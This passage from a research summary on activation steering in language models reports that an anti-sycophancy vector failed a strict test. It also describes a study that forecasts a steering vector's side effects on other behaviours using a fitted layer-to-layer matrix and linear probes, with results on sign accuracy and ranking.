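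The strictest version of the test also requires a good result on the questions where steering works worst, and the anti-sycophancy vector failed that part against all three controls. A vector for continuing English text in French passed the test in both models, so passing is possible.

### Forecasting side effects before steering

Testing every vector on every behaviour requires many steered texts. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* needed about 128,000 for each of three models to cover 67 behaviours. A judge model scored each text from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours, and the researchers fitted a line to show how each score changed with steering strength.

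For each steered behaviour, 22 to 33 of the possible side effects (33% to 50%) were statistically significant. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, and the largest exceeded one point. One pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation, in which steering tended to make the model either more elaborate, with more initiative and explanation, or more terse. About half of the significant effects remained after the researchers removed this pattern.

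The effects were often asymmetric. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18–26% had opposite signs. Cosine similarity cannot predict this asymmetry, because the cosine between two vectors is the same in either order. Cosine similarity and related measures explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects.

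The researchers' own forecast treats the two behaviours differently. The steered behaviour i is represented by its steering vector vᵢ, and the affected behaviour j by a linear probe rⱼ, which reads that behaviour at a later layer. A matrix W, fitted on ordinary text, predicts the later activation from the earlier one. The predicted side effect is

(W vᵢ)·rⱼ

The matrix W accounts for the fact that later layers can carry an edit into an orthogonal direction, as Wollschläger and colleagues observed. For vᵢ = (1, 0) and rⱼ = (0, 1), the dot product is zero, but if W vᵢ = (1, 0.5), the forecast rⱼ · W vᵢ is 0.5.

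For the largest tenth of predicted effects, the forecast got the sign right 68–78% of the time, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common sign. It needed only 1,300 to 2,000 unsteered texts per model. It was less good at ranking side effects. Its predicted order had an average correlation of 0.27 to 0.39 with the measured order, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine similarity and 0.79 to 0.91 between two halves of the measurements. Looking up which behaviours usually change most with other vectors is a better way to find the ones that will change most.

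A gradient could replace the fitted matrix W. Backpropagating the probe's score through the intermediate layers would give the effect of a small edit on that score for each prompt. This would probably not improve the forecast much, because the correlation was still only 0.27 to 0.45 when the researchers ran the steered model and applied the same probes to the actual change in its activations. Most of the error came from the probes, so better detectors of behaviour would help more than a more exact account of how the edit affects later layers.
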